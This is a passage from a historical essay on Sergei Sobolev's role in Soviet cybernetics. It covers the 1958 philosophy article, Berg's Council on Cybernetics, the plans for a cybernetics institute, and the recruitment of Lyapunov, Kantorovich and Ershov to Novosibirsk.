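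They then turned to "adaptive heredity", the idea that organisms inherit mainly useful characteristics. If this happened without natural selection, information about what had proved useful would have to reach the germ cells, from which eggs and sperm develop. For example, if feeding a cow well improved her later calves by heredity, information about the change in her body would have to reach her egg cells and be stored there in a form that the calf could use. They said that no such flow of information was known, and that no Lamarckist, meaning a believer in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, had even tried to find one.

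They didn't name Lysenko, but his school taught that acquired characteristics were inherited, so readers could hardly have failed to see the target. The argument was well chosen. They avoided debating whose philosophy was more materialist, where Lysenko's side had been winning, and asked what physical channel could make such inheritance possible. This doesn't prove that no channel exists, since an unknown one might be found. Their claim that classical genetics agreed fully with cybernetics added little, because the evidence for genes came from breeding experiments and chemistry. But cybernetics was becoming respectable by 1958, and the association could make genetics more respectable too.

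Mathematicians and physicists had their own grievance against Lysenko. The *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), dated 1 April, protested that he and his followers belittled physical and mathematical methods in biology. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, a history of the founding of the Academy's Siberian genetics institute, describes prominent physicists and biologists from defence projects, especially nuclear ones, opposing Lysenkoism at meetings of the Academy's Presidium. Their main argument was the rapid progress of molecular research. Sobolev had also come from the nuclear project, and the article made a similar case in the country's leading philosophy journal.

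### Could a machine think?

The 1955 article insisted on a fundamental, qualitative difference between human thought and the work of a computer. Three years later, Sobolev and Lyapunov wrote that it was probably still impossible to say whether the two differed in principle or the brain was only a more powerful control device. They thought the question belonged more to cybernetics than to philosophy and needed more data. This was a large change for the journal. In 1955 its editors had struck out the phrase "at the present stage" because it left room for machines to replace people later, but in 1958 Sobolev and Lyapunov limited several of their claims about human superiority to "today".

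They also considered an argument from mathematical logic. Emil Post, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve certain classes of problem. The Soviet mathematician Pyotr Novikov had recently shown the same for a classical problem in algebra, deciding whether two expressions stand for the same element of a group. Since people do solve particular cases of such problems, one might conclude that minds can do something machines can't. The authors replied that a powerful machine could also find the solvable cases by trial and error.

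W. Ross Ashby's homeostat showed how a machine might go beyond its designer's plan. It is built to stay stable when disturbed. If it can't, it changes its own connections at random and tries again, so it may settle on an arrangement nobody foresaw. The paper also described American computers that monitored a blast-furnace crew for several months, calculated the values missing from their programs and then ran the furnace themselves.

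They summed up their view by comparing the mind to a line that starts at zero and goes on forever. Any point on the line lies within some segment starting at zero, but no segment contains the whole line. In the same way, one could transfer any particular act of the mind to some machine, but could hardly build one machine that took over all of them.

The comparison assumes what it seems to show. No segment covers the line because the line is infinite, but any finite number of points on it would fit within one long enough segment. A person performs only a finite number of mental acts in a lifetime, so the paper needed a further reason why one machine couldn't cover them all. It gave none and called the comparison a conjecture. It was more definite about practical matters, stating that machines were already better at speed, at trying out variants and at completely forgetting what they no longer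 needed, while people adapted better and formed new concepts.

### Whose ideas were they?

Lyapunov had put forward the idea behind the line and the segment in May 1955, at the editors' meeting on the earlier article. He said there that one could always build a machine to perform any individual act of consciousness, such as a scientific discovery, but that he couldn't imagine a machine handling the whole of human consciousness. Much of the rest had passed through his seminar:

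| Subject in the 1958 article | Earlier talks at the seminar |
|---|---|
| Analysis of military operations | Poletaev, 28 September 1956 |
| Theory of games, including dominoes | Zavidelsky, 2 November 1956; Shreider, 1 March 1957 |
| Ashby's homeostat | Buslenko, 9 November 1956; Savinov, 20 December 1957 |
| The "amplifier principle" | Timofeev-Resovsky, 16 November 1956 |
| Electronic tortoises that imitate animals | Vasilyev, 14 December 1956 |
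| Heredity as information | Lyapunov, 29 March 1957 |

Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who spoke on the amplifier principle, was a geneticist and a friend of Lyapunov's. Lyapunov had worked on the statistics of genetic experiments and attended the seminars of leading geneticists, so he is a much more likely source of the biology than Sobolev. A short passage on how cybernetics affected numerical methods was closer to the work of Sobolev's department, but Lyapunov could have written that too.

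Sobolev's name again comes first, out of Russian alphabetical order. Signing may have been riskier for him this time than in 1955, when, according to Pospelov, Central Committee officials had told the authors that a defence of cybernetics was timely. In 1958 Lysenko still had powerful support, and the paper Sobolev signed argued that the central claim of Lysenko's biology had no known mechanism.

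## What part did Sobolev have in the Council on Cybernetics, the 1961 collection and the new institutes?

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up the Council on Cybernetics, with Aksel Berg as chairman. Sobolev was not on the commission that argued for it or among its known first officers. His main contribution in these years was in Siberia, where his Institute of Mathematics in Novosibirsk took in leading cyberneticians while people in Moscow were still arguing about what an institute of cybernetics should be.

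### A plan from Lyapunov's flat

Lyapunov's circle was discussing a coordinating body almost two years before Berg started work on one. On 17 February 1957, twenty people met in Lyapunov's flat. Pospelov and Fet print the notes Uspensky took at the meeting, which he kept private for more than forty years. Lyapunov said it was hard to keep the work going on enthusiasm alone. He thought a special institute was unrealistic and wanted a coordinating commission.

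Timofeev-Resovsky, who thought all science ran on enthusiasm, suggested asking the Presidium, the Academy's governing board, for a five-person commission that would need no separate funding. He wanted the Presidium to take as little part as possible, to keep the effort from becoming bureaucratic. The meeting chose Lyapunov, Kitov and Poletaev to draft the appeal.

Sobolev was not present, but the physicist Natan Yavlinsky spoke for Sobolev's old institute, the Institute of Atomic Energy, which used the cover name Laboratory of Measuring Instruments. He reported that the institute was ready to lend its computer for cybernetics. It had also asked for lectures on the subject. Sobolev may have encouraged this interest, but Uspensky's notes don't connect him with the offer or the request.

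### How Berg got his Council

Berg had been deputy defence minister for radio electronics until 1957. In late 1958 he got permission to prepare the case for a central institute of cybernetics. He consulted Lyapunov, Kantorovich, Markov and Viktor Glushkov, who worked on computers in Kiev. According to Pospelov, they soon disagreed irreconcilably about what the institute should study and whom it should employ.

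The mathematicians feared that a loosely defined field would attract people with no mathematical training. Their opponents, mostly from the humanities, wanted a general scientific method that would let biology, chemistry, engineering and other subjects share ideas. Three young associates of Kolmogorov had noticed the problem in January 1957. They proposed defining cybernetics as the science of information, in the sense that physics is the science of energy. But they admitted that it already had two parts, one about communication and information and the other about analogies between living and artificial systems.

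Sobolev had avoided this quarrel in print. His 1958 article with Lyapunov listed four definitions without choosing one. Pospelov doesn't name Sobolev among the people Berg consulted.

Berg decided that an institute would have to wait. Some philosophers opposed it, and so did mathematicians and physicists who thought cybernetics was a refuge for mediocre specialists. A council would be easier to set up and might grow into an institute later. The Presidium liked the idea and asked him for a report.

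A commission of twelve prepared it. Berg chaired the commission, with Lyapunov as his deputy and Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied the behaviour of simple automata, as secretary. The other members were the linguists Nikolai Andreev and Vyacheslav Ivanov, the mathematicians Kantorovich, Glushkov and Sergei Yablonsky, and the engineers Yuri Bazilevsky, Igor Poletaev, Vladimir Solodovnikov and Vadim Trapeznikov.

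They defined cybernetics as the theoretical basis for studying control processes and the structure of control systems, wherever such systems occur. One could study a system from outside, as a "black box", by acting on it and recording how it responded, as someone might press the buttons of a lift and note where it goes. One could also look inside, as an engineer might trace the lift's wiring, to find out how the parts were connected and how to build a system that would achieve a given goal. The commission drew up tables that applied both approaches to physical, technical, biological, linguistic and economic systems. This was a clever compromise because it gave the mathematicians an abstract theory and everyone else a branch of it to apply.

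On 10 April 1959 the Presidium unanimously approved the Council. It had no paid staff at first, but by 1961 its paid staff were a deputy chairman, a secretary and a laboratory assistant.

The sources disagree about who Berg's deputies were. The draft resolution named Lyapunov and the communications engineer Aleksandr Kharkevich as deputy leaders of the research programme. Pospelov says that Yakov Khurgin, who worked on information theory, became Berg's deputy and Tsetlin became the secretary. He describes Lyapunov only as an active helper. In the same volume, the programming theorist Rimma Podlovchenko calls Lyapunov Berg's deputy. Perhaps Lyapunov had the scientific title while Khurgin did the daily work.

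### Did Sobolev have a seat?

Sobolev may still have been an ordinary member. The typed draft of the resolution gave the Academy's divisions two weeks to propose the Council's members. Somebody crossed this out and wrote by hand that the Presidium should approve the membership the commission had submitted. So a separate list of members existed by 10 April, but Pospelov and Fet reproduce the draft without it. Berg also pencilled a plan on the back of one copy of the report, assigning the commission's members and several other specialists to different fields. The editors describe the plan but don't give the names.

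Sobolev would have been an obvious choice for the Council, since he was an academician, directed a mathematical institute and had twice defended cybernetics in *Voprosy filosofii*. This makes it plausible that he was a member but doesn't prove it. Pospelov mentions no work by him in his account of the Council's first two years, so if Sobolev was a member, he probably didn't help run it.

### The institute Moscow wanted

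The idea of a central institute came back in 1960, and Markov called a meeting on 25 June. The minutes name twelve participants and don't mention Sobolev. Pospelov's summary doesn't list him either, but it is weaker evidence that he was absent. It lists only eleven participants, leaving out Poletaev, whose remarks are in the minutes.

Much of the discussion was about semiotics, the study of signs and sign systems, including language. In May the Presidium had decided to create an institute of semiotics, and the group hoped to use that decision to get an institute of cybernetics. Lyapunov proposed calling it the Institute of Semiotics and Cybernetics, though he admitted the name was slightly illogical. Uspensky supported the name because he thought semiotics was not part of cybernetics. Markov thought semiotics was the central part of cybernetics, and called the double name harmful because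 it suggested the two could be separated.

They also disagreed about how to begin. Lyapunov wanted to start with a department inside an existing institute, which he thought they could organise in a few days. The linguist Sebastian Shaumyan and the mathematician Roland Dobrushin feared that such a department would never leave its host institute. Poletaev wanted to identify the problems first and then find people who could solve them, while the mathematician Akiva Yaglom wanted to start with people who already had problems to work on. The participants did agree that scattering the researchers among different institutions was doing great harm, and they asked Berg to press for an institute, but he preferred to secure paid posts for the Council and let it grow.

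On 1 September 1961 the Presidium included an Institute of Cybernetics in its building plans. It was to open in Noginsk, near Moscow, between 1963 and 1965, with 300 employees, 100 of them scientists. An undated staffing plan, partly in Lyapunov's handwriting, names Markov, Boris Gnedenko, Ivanov, Lazar Lyusternik, Lyapunov and Kitov as heads of its six departments. Sobolev is missing from this plan too, but he already had his own institute and is unlikely to have wanted to head a department in another.

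Other Soviet republics had moved faster. Georgia and Estonia founded institutes of cybernetics in 1960, and Ukraine founded one under Glushkov in 1962. Pospelov credits Berg with persuading the Georgian academy and supporting Glushkov.

### The 1961 collection

Berg's Council also had to persuade the Party that cybernetics was useful, and economic planning was the obvious place to start. Berg and his colleagues published a version of their 1959 report in the naval journal *Morskoi sbornik*. There they presented cybernetics as a way to manage the fast-growing national economy, and argued that Soviet society could attempt control on a scale that capitalism did not allow. They wanted a Soviet school that avoided both the "bourgeois" habit of treating machines as if they were alive and the failure at home to see what cybernetics could do.

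Berg edited the 1961 collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* and set out a programme for the field in his long introduction. The book came out before the 22nd Party Congress in October, which declared cybernetics one of the major tools for creating a communist society. The American management specialist Donald Malcolm took the economic part seriously, writing in a 1963 review that if any country built a fully integrated economy on cybernetic principles, the Soviet Union would do so before the United States.

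Poletaev's plans suggest how ambitious these hopes were. In June 1961 he proposed that the first large theme of the future Institute of Cybernetics should be the best possible management of the national economy. His list of topics, which Pospelov and Fet print, includes prices, transport and the siting of factories, but also the aesthetic education of the workforce and algorithms for applying labour law.

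There is no good evidence that Sobolev wrote anything for the 1961 collection, but descriptions of the book focus on Berg's introduction, and only a full list of contributors could rule him out.

*Philosophic Questions on Cybernetics*, another Soviet book from 1961, is easy to confuse with Berg's. Ware and Holland (1963) translated its preface and list of articles in *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, a report for the US Air Force. The book grew out of discussions in 1958 and 1959 between supporters of cybernetics and scholars who doubted its methods. Berg and Kolman were among its eleven authors, but Sobolev, Lyapunov and Kitov were not. By then the philosophical defence of cybernetics no longer depended on the three men who had begun it in print. The editors still warned readers to have considerable reservations about applying the laws of technical control to organisms, and even more about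 applying them to society.

### Sobolev's institute in Novosibirsk

The Academy created its Siberian Branch in 1957, and Sobolev became the founding director of its Institute of Mathematics. The institute had its own computing centre, and he started looking for programmers early. Andrei Ershov, who had attended Lyapunov's first programming lectures as a student, recalls in Pospelov and Fet that Sobolev invited him to head a laboratory in Siberia. Ershov was then a third-year postgraduate, so this would have been around 1957. He had been working on a "programming program" for the BESM computer. Such a program turned a general description of a calculation into machine instructions, much as a compiler does today. He says his book about it was the first in the world on automatic programming.

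Kantorovich arrived in 1960. He and Sobolev had been students together in Leningrad, but Kantorovich doesn't say that Sobolev recruited him. The plans for the Siberian Branch included a laboratory for mathematical economics under Kantorovich and the economist Vasily Nemchinov. When the laboratory moved to Novosibirsk, it became a separate department of Sobolev's institute.

Kantorovich's main method is now called linear programming. It finds the best way to use limited resources when both the goal and the limits are linear, meaning that doubling an activity doubles both its results and its costs. Suppose a workshop makes x tables worth 3 roubles each and y shelves worth 2. A table takes two machine-hours and one board, a shelf takes one of each, and the workshop has 8 hours and 5 boards. It must make

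The goal is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to 2x + y ≤ 8, x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best plan is three tables and two shelves, worth 13 roubles. Either one more machine-hour or one more board would raise this to 14, so each is worth one rouble to the workshop. Kantorovich called such values "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". They help to find the best plan and show managers which resources are worth saving.

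The valuations were politically awkward. Soviet economists followed Marx in tracing value to labour, but under Kantorovich's method a board was valuable because the workshop was short of boards. In 1960 the Party journal *Kommunist* published an attack on Kantorovich, which his former collaborator, the geometer Viktor Zalgaller, describes as a denunciation in the style of 1937. A seminar at the Institute of Mathematics adopted a resolution condemning this and similar articles, and Sobolev and the mathematician Andrei Bitsadze signed it. This is better evidence of Sobolev's actions than most stories about his support for cybernetics, because Zalgaller names the document and both signatories.

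Berg was on the same side. In June 1961 *Kommunist* held a meeting about an article Kantorovich had written in reply. Berg said there that Kantorovich's methods were undoubtedly useful and that the question was how to apply them. The journal never printed the article.

Berg's question was hard to answer. Kantorovich and his Novosibirsk colleagues later studied how to divide orders among the country's pipe mills, which had to stop and change their rollers whenever the pipe size changed. They found a plan that would yield another 300,000 tonnes of pipe a year without any losses. A deputy minister accepted the calculation but told Kantorovich that one agency decided what each mill made and another decided where the pipes went. Neither would give up its powers, so the plan would require changing the whole system of management.

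### When did Lyapunov move, and who brought him?

Lyapunov was the institute's most important recruit for cybernetics. Sobolev had hired him before, in 1952, as a professor in his own department at Moscow University. The geneticist Vadim Ratner, who got to know Lyapunov in 1961, writes that Lyapunov came to Novosibirsk at the invitation of Sobolev and Mikhail Lavrentyev, the mathematician who led the Siberian Branch.

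Pospelov dates the move to 1962, but Ratner, Podlovchenko and Lyapunov's colleague Boris Trakhtenbrot all give 1961. So does the preface to a book that Lyapunov's daughter edited, Lyapunova and Fet (2001), *Алексей Андреевич Ляпунов* ("Aleksey Andreevich Lyapunov"). On 18 October 1961 an Academy official wrote to Lyapunov at his Moscow institute, asking him to name somebody to take charge of building the institute in Noginsk. Late 1961 is therefore the most likely date, though the official may have used an old address.

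Sobolev helped to bring Lyapunov to Siberia, but Lyapunov himself played the decisive part in creating the institute's cybernetics department, according to both Trakhtenbrot and Lyapunov's daughter's volume. Trakhtenbrot adds that many of Lyapunov's students and followers had already moved to Novosibirsk on Lyapunov's initiative. By the end of 1961 the institute had mathematical economics and the beginnings of a cybernetics group, and the Siberian Branch had a programming laboratory to which Sobolev had invited Ershov.

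At a party for newly qualified geneticists in 1965, Lyapunov told them that such a friendly atmosphere would be impossible in his own institute. A few years later he left for Lavrentyev's Institute of Hydrodynamics. Ratner thinks that many mathematicians wanted theorems from Lyapunov and had little patience with his preaching about science. Ratner doesn't say which side Sobolev took.

### Whose papers survived?

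Much of this history comes from the papers of a few families. For their 1998 volume, Pospelov and Fet used the archives of Lyapunov, Kantorovich and Poletaev, which their children provided, and the large collection Haase-Rapoport left. Susanna Maschan, the Council's secretary, supplied material about Berg. The editors acknowledge no comparable archive from Sobolev's family, so it isn't surprising that Lyapunov appears on hundreds of pages and Sobolev mostly in passing.

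Sobolev's absence is stronger evidence in some documents than in others. Uspensky listed the people at the 1957 meeting while they sat in front of him, so Sobolev almost certainly wasn't there. But missing a meeting doesn't show a lack of interest. Kitov is missing from the 1959 commission and the June 1960 minutes, although he had helped to start the campaign. An academician could also do a good deal for cybernetics in a private conversation with the Academy's president or a Central Committee official, and Lyapunov's family would have had no reason to record such a conversation.

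Sobolev did more for Lyapunov's cause than the lists of meetings and committees show. Podlovchenko mentions in a single sentence that Lyapunov and Sobolev prepared a letter to the Central Committee about the state of genetics, which fifteen leading mathematicians signed. The volume by Lyapunova and Fet includes a letter from Sobolev to Lyapunov dated 26 December 1955, and a review by Sobolev among documents defending Lyapunov's work. Kolmogorov and Lavrentyev also wrote reviews in its defense, and Berg took part in the correspondence.
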